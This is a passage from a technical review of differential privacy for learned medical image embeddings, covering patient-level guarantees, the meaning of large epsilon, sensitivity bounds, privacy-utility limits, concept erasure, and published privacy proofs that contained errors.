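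Medical datasets often contain several records per patient. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used a chest radiograph collection with about 4.3 images per patient, and they state that its privacy guarantee is per record. Their CT collection has one scan per patient, so its guarantee is per individual. The difference between these guarantees also explains how Knolle and colleagues could find patients whose exposure exceeded the record-level limit.

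OpenDP's *The Local Model* uses taxi trips to illustrate the choice of what to protect. A guarantee for single trips hides whether a particular trip took place but may reveal roughly how many trips a person took. A record-level guarantee for hospital visits could similarly hide one visit while revealing that someone was a frequent patient, which may suggest a serious illness.

A developer can obtain a patient-level guarantee by treating all of a patient's images as one record and clipping their combined gradient. Using only one image per patient also works, but it discards the patient's other images.

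### Conclusions from population facts

Differential privacy doesn't prevent anyone from learning facts about a population and applying them to a person. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has affected him, but its conclusion would have been the same without his data, so this is not a leak under the definition of differential privacy.

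Critics sometimes treat such inferences as failures of DP. In 2021, Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and the team concluded that the new system might not protect privacy universally. Ten specialists in DP and cryptography replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the predictions relied on general relationships between surname, place and ethnicity, and that counting this as a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

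The reply is right about what the definition covers, and a definition that prohibited such inferences would also prohibit most medical research. But it does not help someone whose illness an insurer has correctly guessed. A model trained with strong DP may still be very good at inferring a disease, or a patient's sex, from a scan. Preventing misuse of those inferences requires other measures, such as limits on who can use the model and for what purpose.

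### What a large epsilon is worth

A guarantee with a large ε can be mathematically valid and still rule out very little. The blog *Ted is writing things* lists an Apple system that learns new words from what people type, using local DP with ε = 16 per user per day. At that value, the guarantee allows a probability ratio of up to about 8.9 million.

The pair (ε, δ) can also understate how much protection a procedure gives, because the exact shape of the noise often implies a tighter limit than the definition does. The table shows the highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with δ = 0.00001. The last column is for a result protected by Gaussian noise and is based on the exact values that Gomez and colleagues calculated.

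| ε | Limit from ε and δ alone | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 7.8% |

DP-SGD can behave similarly. Gomez and colleagues analysed a training run on small photographs with ε = 8. At a false-positive rate of 10%, no attack could detect more than 61% of members, whereas the limit implied by (ε, δ) alone would have allowed an attack to detect nearly all of them. Detecting 61% would still be substantial leakage, and the tighter limit only caps an attack's AUC at 0.87.

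Comparing two values of ε can also mislead if their δ values differ. With Gaussian noise, ε = 8 at a δ of one in a billion is more private than ε = 6 at a δ of one in 100,000. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a single number that summarises the whole curve of possible error rates.

Supporters of large budgets reply that membership inference is the easiest attack to carry out, and that patients have more to fear from reconstruction of their scans. The mathematics partly supports them. According to Gomez and colleagues, the same curve limits reconstruction if we replace the false-positive rate with the attacker's chance of success without the release. With Gaussian noise and ε = 8, an attacker who would otherwise succeed once in 10,000 attempts could succeed at most about 2% of the time.

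For much larger budgets, the evidence that DP protects patients is experimental. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report that, in earlier work on children's chest X-rays, DP stopped the reconstruction attacks they tried. Ziller and colleagues later found that DP stopped known attacks even with very large budgets. These experiments tested only particular attackers. When the proven limit on an attack's success is close to 100%, a better attack could succeed without contradicting the theorem.

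## Why is it hard to prove a privacy bound for a learned feature map?

Differential privacy (DP) needs random noise matched to the sensitivity of the computation. DP-SGD adds such noise during training, but the finished encoder normally adds none when it turns a patient's scan into an embedding, and designers rarely build encoders so that their sensitivity can be calculated. Some obstacles to proving a privacy bound for the embeddings come from the way deep networks work. Others would remain with any encoder, because a hospital wants the embeddings to hide the patient but reveal the diagnosis.

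### No noise, no finite epsilon

An ordinary encoder gives a new scan no DP guarantee, because it always computes the same embedding from the same scan. An attacker who has the encoder and two patients' scans can compute both embeddings and check which one the hospital released. If the embeddings differ, even in the last decimal place of one number, this check always identifies the right scan, which is impossible under DP with a finite ε and any useful δ.

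The same conclusion holds if the hospital makes the embedding coarser, for example by rounding every number or releasing a single "yes" or "no" instead of 512 numbers. If two possible scans give different outputs, the attacker can tell them apart with certainty, so a deterministic encoder has a finite ε only if it gives every scan the same output.

Adding randomness to one part of the output may not be enough either. *LAPIS* replaces a radiograph's identity component with a random blend from two donors but leaves the clinical component unchanged. If two patients' clinical components produce non-overlapping sets of possible images, an attacker who knows both sets can always tell the patients apart. Random-looking distortion can also fail in practice. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, rebuilt nearly identical copies of images that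 the InstaHide scheme had blended with other images and scrambled by flipping the signs of random pixels.

A deterministic encoder can leak very little and still have an infinite ε. An encoder that reveals only whether a lung has collapsed has an infinite ε, and so does one that outputs the patient's name. Because ε is the same for both, a hospital with a deterministic encoder has to add noise or prove a different kind of privacy guarantee.

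### How far can one scan move the embedding?

The hospital needs to know the encoder's sensitivity to choose how much noise to add. When each patient's release has to be private by itself, any two records count as neighbours (Habernal, 2021, *When differential privacy meets NLP*), so the sensitivity is the greatest distance between the embeddings of any two possible scans.

A Lipschitz constant would help to calculate it. This is a number L that limits how much a function f can stretch the distance between two inputs:

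‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

For a single linear layer, the smallest valid L is the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen a vector. For a deep network, multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles differences in direction A and halves those in direction B, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But the two layers together return every difference to its original size, so their true constant is 1. With 50 layers alternating in this way, the product is about 10¹⁵, while the true constant is still 1.

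*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (Hwang, Li and Maeng, 2026) points out that computing the exact constant of a deep network is NP-hard. No known method is guaranteed to finish in a reasonable time for every large network. The hospital could instead encode many pairs of scans and record the largest stretch. Like a failed attack, this gives only a lower bound, because an untested pair may be stretched further.

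Even an encoder with a small Lipschitz constant can have a large sensitivity. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between an all-black and an all-white image of 512 by 512 pixels is √262,144 = 512. An encoder with L = 1 could therefore have a sensitivity of 512. No patient's radiograph is all black or all white, but sensitivity is defined over every input the encoder accepts.

The hospital can avoid this calculation by clipping, which shrinks any embedding longer than a fixed limit, however the encoder produced it. *CityGuard* (2026), which describes a system for finding people across city cameras, uses clipping to give a deterministic encoder a finite sensitivity. With a limit of 1, all embeddings lie inside a ball of radius 1, so any two are at most 2 apart and the sensitivity is at most 2.

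This bound is known but large. The noise has to hide a distance of 2, even though real patients' embeddings may all lie within 0.1 of one another. Lowering the clipping limit reduces the noise in proportion, but once the limit is below the length of the embeddings, it shrinks the signal by the same proportion. The hospital could first subtract a typical embedding and clip what remains more tightly, but it would have to obtain that embedding without using data from the patients it wants to protect.

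The proof also has to use the right measure of distance for the type of noise. The amount of Gaussian noise needed depends on the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, but the amount of Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Habernal shows that this sum can reach 2√n when embeddings of n numbers are clipped to a Euclidean length of 1. For 512 numbers, the sum can reach about 45, while the Euclidean distance is at most 2.

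Developers can avoid some of these problems by designing a network so that a bound can be proved. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* proves a sensitivity bound for a specially built layer that summarises a table of private records, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of records. The model then adds noise to the summary. But this protects only the people whose records are in the table, and a hospital cannot obtain the same bound for an existing image encoder.

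### Noise 220 times as long as the signal

Suppose a hospital clips 512-number embeddings to length 1, so that the sensitivity is 2. It wants a δ of 0.00001 and an ε just under 1, where the proof of the classical Gaussian formula still applies. The standard deviation of the noise is then

σ = 2 × √(2 ln(1.25/0.00001)) / 1 ≈ 9.7

The hospital has to add noise of this size to each of the 512 numbers. The squared length of the noise vector is on average 512 × σ², so its length is about 9.7 × √512, or roughly 220, while the embedding has a length of at most 1.

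Calibrating the noise exactly lowers σ only to about 7.5, which leaves the noise about 170 times as long as the longest embedding. Using 16 numbers per embedding instead of 512 also shortens the noise vector, to a length of about 39 under the classical formula.

The ratio of 220 overstates how hard diagnosis is, because a classifier needs only the direction that separates sick from healthy patients and can ignore the noise in the other 511 directions. Even in the best case, with every sick patient at one end of the ball and every healthy patient at the other, the groups are only 2 apart, with noise of 9.7 along the line between them. A classifier that splits this line at its midpoint has a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates for sick and healthy patients) of 54%, or 55% with the exact calibration. Shortening the embedding does not improve this, because the noise in each direction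 stays the same.

Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, used 64-number features to sort small photographs into ten classes. Without noise, their classifier was right 83.7% of the time. With exactly calibrated Gaussian noise, accuracy fell to 10.5% at ε = 1 and 14.2% at ε = 10, compared with 10% for guessing.

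### Hiding the patient also hides the diagnosis

Better kinds of noise can beat 54%, but there is a limit that no kind of noise can beat. Suppose a hospital releases one noisy result for each patient, and each release is ε-locally private. A doctor applies a test to the release that answers "sick" or "healthy". Let TPR be the chance that the test calls a sick patient sick, and FPR the chance that it calls a healthy patient sick. A sick patient and a healthy patient count as neighbours here, just as any other two patients do, so the usual inequalities apply:

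TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR)

Both inequalities hold for every pair of patients, so they also hold for the average rates in the two groups. Now add them. The left sides sum to twice the balanced accuracy, A. The right sides sum to e^ε × (2 − 2A). Therefore

2A ≤ e^ε × (2 − 2A)

A ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 95% at ε = 3, and a small δ barely changes it. It doesn't depend on the encoder, the type of noise or the skill of the doctor, so better engineering can't raise it.

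The hospital can reach the limit above by working out the diagnosis from the original scan and reporting it with randomised response. Under the formula in *Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy* (2020), a yes-or-no label stays unchanged with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is exactly that limit. But the release then contains only a noisy diagnosis, which defeats the purpose of sharing an embedding. If the hospital reported fourteen findings this way and split a total ε of 1 evenly among them, each report would be right only 51.8% of the time.

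Balanced accuracy overstates how useful the result is for rare diseases. If 1% of patients have a disease, a positive result at ε = 1 can raise a patient's probability of having it to at most 2.7%.

The conflict is milder at moderate values of ε. At ε = 3, a single yes-or-no diagnosis could be right 95% of the time, while an attacker who starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the right patient could reach at most about 1 in 500. Released data can therefore preserve a diagnosis while identification in a large archive stays difficult, because telling two groups apart takes much less information than identifying one person among thousands. But an attacker who has already narrowed the choice to two patients could also be right 95% of the time. Further releases about the same patient would also add to the total ε.

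### A weaker kind of privacy has a similar problem

Local DP hides everything about a scan, including the diagnosis. A hospital might accept a weaker guarantee, that nobody can tell apart the encoded scans of two patients with the same diagnosis. An encoder that outputs only the correct diagnosis would meet this guarantee perfectly, but Carlini and colleagues prove that useful encoders mostly cannot meet it.

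Suppose a classifier gets the diagnosis right from a randomised encoding 70% of the time, for both sick and healthy patients. If the encodings of patients with the same diagnosis cannot be told apart, the classifier must be right 70% of the time for each patient. Anyone with the encoder and a scan could then encode the scan hundreds of times, classify each encoding and take a majority vote, which would almost always be right. So the encoder either can be used to build a nearly perfect diagnostic program, which nobody has for most diseases, or allows someone to tell patients with the same diagnosis apart.

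A related theorem covers encodings that are useful for many unrelated tasks. Each task that a classifier can read from the encoding gives the attacker another clue about whose encoding it is. This is a particular problem for foundation models, whose embeddings researchers share because they work for many tasks.

### Models learned from many noisy releases

These limits apply only to reading a diagnosis from one patient's protected release. A researcher who wants to learn what a collapsed lung looks like in general can combine many patients' releases, and the noise partly cancels out.

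In the example with 512 numbers, averaging the embeddings of 10,000 patients reduces the noise in each direction from 9.7 to about 0.1, which is low enough for a large difference between sick and healthy patients to be detectable. The full noise vector still has a length of about 2.2, so the average embedding as a whole remains unreliable. With a million patients, the noise vector's length falls to about 0.22.

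*Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy* trains classifiers on noisy embeddings and noisy labels, accounting for the known noise distribution. The trained classifier can then work on embeddings without noise. A hospital could use such a model on its own patients' original scans, and the 73% limit would not apply because nobody releases those scans.

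Carlini and colleagues also calculate how much must leak when the encoded data only need to produce an accurate model. An attacker can still tell apart two datasets that differ in one patient, but the theorem guarantees an advantage over guessing of only about 1/(3n) for n patients. With 10,000 patients, the attacker would be right about 50.003% of the time instead of 50%. Useful learning and strong privacy are therefore compatible when there are many patients. The difficulty is with sharing an embedding meant to be useful for one particular patient.

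### What a defeated adversary proves

Most feature-space methods avoid adding heavy noise by training the encoder against an adversary. If the adversary fails, this bounds only what attackers of the same kind can recover, and only if training found the best attacker of that kind.

Whether an embedding reveals an attribute can depend on the attacker's method. Suppose an embedding is a single number. Half the patients with a chest tube have the value −1 and the other half have +1, while all patients without a tube have the value 0. The average is 0 both with and without a tube, so a linear classifier fitted by least squares gives every patient the same score. An attacker who squares the number gets 1 for every patient with a tube and 0 for everyone else.

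This happens with real embeddings too. He and colleagues applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, to 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, using four encoders. A linear classifier fitted to the erased embeddings scored an AUC of exactly 0.5 on those same embeddings, as LEACE guarantees. On new people, linear attackers averaged AUCs of 0.54 to 0.55, and small nonlinear networks 0.86 to 0.90.

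Training against a nonlinear adversary does not solve the problem. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that adversarial models can be hard to train and that removal is often incomplete. An adversary may fail because its training got stuck, and a new classifier may then recover what it missed. Some other methods apply a fixed nonlinear transformation to the embedding and then erase linearly, but these protect only against attackers who use the same transformation and a linear classifier. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as largely open, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also states that defeating an adversary does not by itself guarantee removal.

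Testing against every possible attacker would not work either, because with a finite number of patients, a complicated enough function can always appear to predict the attribute, even when the embedding contains no information about it. Akbari and colleagues therefore assume that any real dependence is smooth, so that small changes in the embedding go with small changes in the prediction. Their method directly reduces a measure of nonlinear dependence and resisted the nonlinear attackers they tried, but the measure is estimated from samples, so it still relies on this assumption.

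### Mutual information is an average

Some researchers limit or estimate mutual information instead of relying on an adversary. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one variable reveals about another. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it also covers nonlinear relationships, but it is an average over patients.

Suppose, as in the "name and shame" example, that a release exposes only one person. It prints "patient 17" for one of an archive's 10,000 patients and the same meaningless word for everyone else. The mutual information between the release and the patient's identity is

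(1/10,000) × log₂(10,000) + (9,999/10,000) × log₂(10,000/9,999) ≈ 0.0015 bits

Full identification of every patient would take 13.3 bits, so a report of 0.0015 would look excellent.

Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, use a stricter measure, which is the factor by which the best possible attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises, in the worst case over everything the attacker might want to guess. In the example, someone who guesses the patient's identity is right 2 times in 10,000 instead of once, so the factor is at least 2. This is a clearer warning than 0.0015 bits, but it does not show that one person is completely exposed. The ratio in the definition of DP shows this, because it is infinite for patient 17.

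### Identity and disease share the same anatomy

Methods for separating identity from disease assume that a clean split exists. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, for example, assumes that part of an embedding is independent of the attribute to hide. He et al. prove that, at least for linear classifiers, no clean split exists when the diagnosis and the attribute tend to occur together.

Their case is a hospital that wants to reveal collapsed lungs but hide chest tubes. In their data, 88% of the radiographs with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Let a linear diagnostic score be higher by d, on average, for patients with a collapsed lung. Suppose also that the score reveals nothing more about tubes, so that patients with the same diagnosis have the same average score whether or not they have one. Then the difference in average score between patients with and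 without tubes is

0.88 × d − 0.11 × d = 0.77 × d

Linear erasure forces this difference to be zero. Either d is zero, so a linear classifier can't use the embedding to detect collapsed lungs, or the classifier's score depends on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, which leaks information about the tube.

Both problems appeared in the experiment. After erasure, the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. Among patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still detect tubes with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. The AUC of a nonlinear diagnostic network fell by only 0.021, which means that much of the information about disease remained in a form that linear classifiers could not use.

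He and colleagues then changed the goal. Their own method allows whatever the diagnosis already reveals about tubes and removes only the linear differences among patients with the same diagnosis. The linear classifier recovered to 0.865, and the attack stayed about the same, at 0.767. The better definition of the leak therefore saved most of the accuracy but did not stop nonlinear attackers.

Identity is harder to separate from diagnosis than a chest tube is, because some diagnoses help identify the patient. A doctor may need to know about an enlarged heart, a curved spine or an old rib fracture, but any of these can also help someone recognise the patient's next radiograph. If an anonymiser removes the finding, the doctor loses it. The two also overlapped in *LAPIS*, where the clinical part could still be used to link patients and the identity part could still be used to predict disease.

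Stadler and colleagues prove a more general theorem, which rules out embeddings that contain only the information needed for a task, whatever the training method. Suppose an embedding raises the accuracy of a diagnosis from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. Then an attacker can guess some other attribute at least 1.6 times as well with the embedding as without it, even if the attacker already knows the true diagnosis. The theorem assumes that every diagnosis is possible for every scan, however unlikely, which is reasonable when labels contain mistakes or doctors disagree.

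The theorem refutes the broad claim that an embedding can reveal the diagnosis and nothing more. But the other attribute it reveals may not be the patient's identity or anything else sensitive. It could be an artificial combination of facts that no attacker would care about. A hospital could still hope to hide a particular attribute that has little to do with the disease.

### Parts of the method that came from patient data

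A proof usually treats the encoder and its settings as fixed, but developers have fitted most of them to patient data. They trained the encoder on scans and may have used the same scans to choose the clipping limit, the directions that represent identity, or the threshold for rejecting an image.

A privacy proof can fail when a setting is computed from the private data, even if the noise is otherwise correct. Suppose a hospital sets the clipping limit to the length of the longest embedding in its data, scales the noise to that limit, and announces how much noise it added. One unusual patient has an embedding of length 3.6, and the next longest is 1.2. Including that patient makes the noise three times as large. Anyone who can compute the patient's embedding can then tell from the amount of noise whether the patient was included, without examining any released embeddings.

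Ha and colleagues state the condition that prevents this. Their method reshapes the noise to preserve the directions that matter for a prediction. Its proof requires the developer to set the directions, the amounts of noise and the clipping limit from public information before processing any private record. If the only suitable data are private, the fitted parts need their own privacy guarantee. *Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy* uses central DP for the people whose data trained the encoder and local DP for those whose embeddings are collected later.

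Another problem with fitted parts is that a claim of erasure may hold only for the patients used in the fitting. When He and colleagues fitted their method to the same embeddings that they released, linear attackers scored about 0.50 among patients with the same diagnosis. The score rose to 0.624 when they tested the method on patients who were not used to fit it. Their estimate of one of the directions the method removes was rough, because it depended on only about 100 radiographs that showed a tube but no collapsed lung, in a space of 768 dimensions.

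The hospital can restore the exact guarantee by fitting the method to the patients in the release. But the method then depends on those patients, and a privacy proof would also have to account for that dependence.

### What would a weaker guarantee assume?

DP arguably sets an unrealistic standard, because its inequality has to hold even when the two inputs are a black image and a white one, and the attacker already has both candidate scans. A hospital may only want to know that a typical attacker can't rebuild a typical patient's radiograph. Weaker guarantees can address that question with less noise or none, but they depend on assumptions instead of covering the worst case.

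One option is to bound the attacker's average error, as Hwang and colleagues do for reconstructing an image from its embedding. Their bound can work for deterministic encoders. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the encoder outputs the first and discards the second. If the second pixel's brightness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 and is independent of the first, no attacker can do better than guess its mean. The mean squared error is then at least 0.2² = 0.04 for that pixel, or 0.02 averaged over both pixels.

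This guarantee avoids the problem of infinite ε because it limits reconstruction, and two patients can have clearly different embeddings that are both hard to turn back into images. However, it does not cover linkage. In the example, the feature map preserves the first pixel exactly, and an attacker could use that pixel to match the patient's records.

The bound relies on several assumptions:

- The hospital knows how images vary among patients. Hwang and colleagues estimate this with an image generator.
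- The distribution of images is smooth. Real images do not satisfy this, so they add a little noise to each one before the analysis.
- For an encoder without noise, there are some directions in which it ignores small changes in every image. If no direction is lost for all images, the bound is zero.
- An average error is good enough. Some patients may be much easier to reconstruct than others.

The bound was tested on handwritten digits and small photographs, which have far fewer pixels than medical scans. The analysis assumes an attacker who knows the encoder and how images vary in general, but has no separate information about the patient. An attacker with an earlier radiograph of the same patient can start from a much better guess, and a bound calculated for the general population wouldn't cover that case.

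Another option is to let protection weaken as inputs get further apart. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes this as metric local DP. Similar inputs must produce nearly indistinguishable results, but very different inputs may be easier to tell apart. For example, a mechanism might allow probability ratios up to e^(10 × distance). The ratio would be at most 2.7 for two embeddings 0.1 apart, but could reach about 485 million for two at opposite ends of a ball of radius 1.

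This assumes that distance has a useful meaning. If the hospital measures distance between embeddings, a small distance may not correspond to any difference a patient would recognise, as Hwang and colleagues point out. If it measures distance between scans, it needs the encoder's Lipschitz constant again. The guarantee is also weakest for patients whose embeddings lie far from everyone else's, which is a serious drawback in medicine because unusual patients are often already the most exposed.

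A distribution-dependent guarantee counts the natural variation among patients as part of the randomness. For example, the theorem in *Power Mechanism* (Vepakomma and Ponkshe, 2025) covers a deterministic, invertible encoder and depends on an estimate of the data distribution. Such a guarantee assumes that the estimate is right and that the attacker knows little more about the patient than the estimate contains. Neither assumption is safe when a second hospital has scanned the same person.

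## Which methods do obtain a proof for features, and where have the proofs gone wrong?

Several methods come with a privacy proof for learned features. Some protect the person whose scan produced the embedding, while others protect the patients whose scans trained the network. Some published proofs are wrong, usually because of a small error in the step that relates the amount of noise to how much one person's data can affect the result.

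### Clipping and adding noise

*Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy* gives the simplest sound construction. The last layer of the encoder adds up the absolute values of the numbers in an embedding. If the total exceeds a limit l, the layer shrinks the embedding until the total equals l. D, the sum of the absolute differences between any two embeddings, is then at most 2l.

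The person who holds the record adds Laplace noise, which follows a sharply peaked curve, to each number. If the noise has scale b, no output can be more than

e^(D/b)

times as likely with one record as with another. Setting b = 2l/ε makes this factor at most e^ε, whatever the encoder does. This proves ε-local DP for one record. An image redrawn from the noisy embedding has the same guarantee, because redrawing it is post-processing.

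### How ADePT used the wrong distance

In 2021 Krishna, Gupta and Dupuy, from Amazon's Alexa group, published ADePT, which attempted something very similar for text. It encodes what a user said, clips the embedding, adds Laplace noise and decodes the result into a new sentence, which was supposed to satisfy local DP.

ADePT clips the Euclidean length of the embedding to a limit C. Its one-sentence proof of the sensitivity was that two points in a sphere of radius C are at most 2C apart. This is true of Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but Laplace noise must be scaled to the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates.

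Habernal refuted ADePT's proof with two embeddings of two numbers each. If the clipping bound C is 3, the embeddings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both have length 2.83, so clipping does not change them. Their absolute differences add up to 4 + 4 = 8, which is more than the maximum of 6 used in the proof. The probability ratio can therefore reach e^(8ε/6), which is above the limit of e^ε claimed in ADePT.

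With n numbers per embedding, the true sensitivity is 2C√n. The ADePT paper does not report n, but for typical values between 32 and 1,024, the true sensitivity is about 6 to 32 times the one it used. Habernal concludes that ADePT is not differentially private, which is right for the ε that ADePT claimed. The noise still gives a guarantee, but with ε multiplied by √n. With 1,024 numbers, a claimed ε of 1 becomes 32, which allows a probability ratio of about 79 trillion.

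A worst-case error might not affect many real users, so Habernal estimated how many data points lacked the promised protection. He didn't have the trained model, so he simulated 10,000 embeddings and counted the pairs that were more than 2C apart. Even with only 32 numbers per embedding, almost none of the points had the claimed protection. When embeddings have many dimensions, the typical case is close to the worst case because small differences across the dimensions add up.

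Clipping the sum of absolute values, as in the sound construction above, could repair ADePT, and so could adding √n times as much noise. Habernal expects either repair to make the rewritten text less useful. The good results in the original paper therefore came partly from adding too little noise.

### Noise that was always positive

DPText, a system described in several papers between 2019 and 2021, failed for a different reason. Habernal (2022) examined it in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* because its accuracy looked too good for such small values of ε.

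DPText generates Laplace noise by putting a uniformly random number through a formula. The number should be between −0.5 and 0.5, but the papers give the range as 0 to 1. Half of the draws then require the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined, and the rest always give positive noise. If a record is either 0 or 1 and the noisy output is 0.1, the record must have been 0. The privacy loss is therefore infinite, although the proof for correctly drawn Laplace noise is valid. The source code was not public, so this analysis relies on the published formulas, which Habernal confirmed with the DPText team.

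Habernal also proposes a simple test for errors like these. The tester runs the mechanism millions of times on a record of all zeros and on a record of all ones, then guesses each original by rounding the outputs and taking a majority vote. If the guesses are right more often than ε allows, the privacy claim is almost certainly false. For ADePT's noise on records of two numbers, with a claimed ε of 0.1, the test measured a privacy loss of 0.195. Passing the test does not prove privacy, because it shows only that this attack failed.

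### Moving the noise away from the diagnosis

Noise large enough for a valid local privacy guarantee usually overwhelms the signal in an embedding. Ha and colleagues reduce the damage with a public classifier that performs the same task. They compute its Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each number in the embedding, to find the directions that matter for the prediction. The method stretches the embedding along those directions and shrinks it along the others, clips it, adds equal noise in every direction, and reverses the scaling.

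Suppose an embedding has two numbers, (0.5, 0.5), and only the first matters for the diagnosis. The method might multiply the first by 1.8 and the second by 0.2, which gives (0.9, 0.1). The absolute values still add up to 1, so a clipping limit of 1 does not change the embedding, and the noise stays the same size. Dividing by 1.8 and 0.2 after adding the noise leaves the first number with 0.56 times the usual noise and the second with five times the usual noise.

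However, clipping then distorts the embeddings more. An embedding of (1, 0) becomes (1.8, 0), which clipping shortens to (1, 0), so the final result is centred on (0.56, 0). Ha and colleagues found that the benefit usually outweighed this distortion. Their photograph classifier did best with a limit so tight that it shortened about 90% of the embeddings in the public data.

The proof covers the whole procedure because clipping bounds the stretched embedding, the noise gives local DP within that bound, and reversing the stretch is post-processing. The guarantee therefore has the same ε as the underlying noise method, as long as the choice of directions and limits doesn't depend on the private records.

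In tests on the ten-class photographs, the best results came from PrivUnit2, which releases a random direction that tends to point roughly the same way as the embedding. At ε = 7.5, reshaping raised accuracy from 29.3% to 49.8%; accuracy without noise was 83.7%. Replacing the Jacobian's directions with those in which the data varied most reduced accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing.

At ε = 1, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 14.1%. By the same argument that limits accuracy on a yes-or-no diagnosis to 73%, the limit for ten equally common classes is e^ε/(e^ε + 9), or 23%, so even a perfect method could not do much better. At ε = 7.5 the limit is above 99%, but the privacy guarantee is much weaker. An attacker who starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the right person could raise that chance to 15%.

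None of these tests used medical data. The method also suits a hospital with one task in mind better than one that wants to share general-purpose features, because the directions that receive extra noise may matter for another diagnosis.

### What is the distance between two patients?

Metric privacy, also called Lipschitz privacy, lets protection weaken with distance. Vepakomma and Ponkshe define it as follows for a randomised method M, any two records x and x′, and any set S of results:

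|ln Pr[M(x) ∈ S] − ln Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]| ≤ ε × ‖x − x′‖

Here ε is the privacy loss per unit of distance. Two records at distance λ have an ordinary DP guarantee with parameter ελ, so an ε of 0.5 means little unless the developer states the unit and how far apart real patients' records are.

Measuring distance in pixels has the perverse result that the guarantee hides the diagnosis in a medical image much better than it hides the patient's identity. Suppose two patients' radiographs, each 512 by 512 pixels, differ in brightness by 0.1 at every pixel. The Euclidean distance between them is 0.1 × 512 = 51.2. Adding a small nodule to one of them might change 100 pixels by 0.3 each, a distance of only 3. With ε = 1 per unit, the probability ratio can reach e^51 for the two patients but only e^3, or about 20, for the nodule.

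Distances between embeddings are not obviously better. Linkage works because an encoder tends to place scans of the same person closer together than scans of different people. A metric guarantee based on these distances therefore makes a scan hard to distinguish from the same patient's other scans, but does less to stop someone distinguishing that patient from everyone else. The guarantee would help more if the encoder placed patients with the same diagnosis close together, but the hospital would have to show that its encoder does this.

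### The gap in the Power Mechanism

Vepakomma and Ponkshe's Power Mechanism trains an encoder with a penalty that is meant to enforce metric privacy. Their main theorem says that an invertible encoder is private if

‖∇ ln f(x) − ∇ ln |det J(x)|‖ ≤ ε

for every record x. Here f(x) is how common the record is in the population, |det J(x)| is how much the encoder stretches the space around it, and ∇ is the rate of change as x changes. The left side is how quickly the population frequency of the embeddings changes from one record to the next.

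This differs from the quantity in the definition, which compares the possible outputs for one given record with those for another. The encoder adds no noise, so each record has only one possible output.

A small example shows that the difference matters. Suppose a record is a single brightness value, all values between 0 and 1 are equally common, and the encoder releases the value unchanged. Neither f nor the stretching varies, so the left side is zero and the theorem gives ε = 0, which would mean perfect privacy, even though the hospital has published the raw record. The attacker needs no outside knowledge about the patient to read it, so the theorem fails even if we assume a less informed attacker.

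The Power Mechanism also includes a δ for the chance that its estimate of f is wrong. This δ accounts for uncertainty in the analysis but can't replace randomness in the release. Since the encoder is invertible, anyone who obtains the encoder can in principle recover each record exactly from its embedding.

On a dataset about forest types, the Power Mechanism reached 85.7% accuracy at a stated ε of 1, compared with 65.4% for a network trained with DP. These accuracies are not comparable if the Power Mechanism's ε is not a DP guarantee. Vepakomma and Ponkshe also report that an attack that tried to recover the records' categories succeeded for 0.36% of records. The same attack succeeded for only 3.63% when the embeddings had no protection, so it was too weak to reveal much about the privacy of either the protected or the unprotected embeddings.

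### Setting the noise by simulation

Calculating the sensitivity of a deep network is often infeasible. *PAC Privacy* (Xiao and Devadas, 2022) avoids the calculation by measuring how much the output varies in practice. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory.

A PAC guarantee starts with a probability distribution for the secret data and a definition of a successful attack, such as naming the right patient. It then limits the success rate of any attacker who knows the distribution and the method and sees the output. If the best attacker would succeed with probability q without the release and p with it, then

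p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

where I is the mutual information between the secret and the release, measured with natural logarithms.

To keep I within a budget, the hospital repeatedly draws data from the distribution, runs the encoder, and records how much the outputs vary in each direction. It then adds more Gaussian noise in the directions with more variation. The encoder can be a black box, as long as its outputs have limited length. The noise formula gives only an upper bound on I, which *Residual-PAC Privacy* (2025) calls a Gaussian surrogate, so the hospital may add more noise than necessary.

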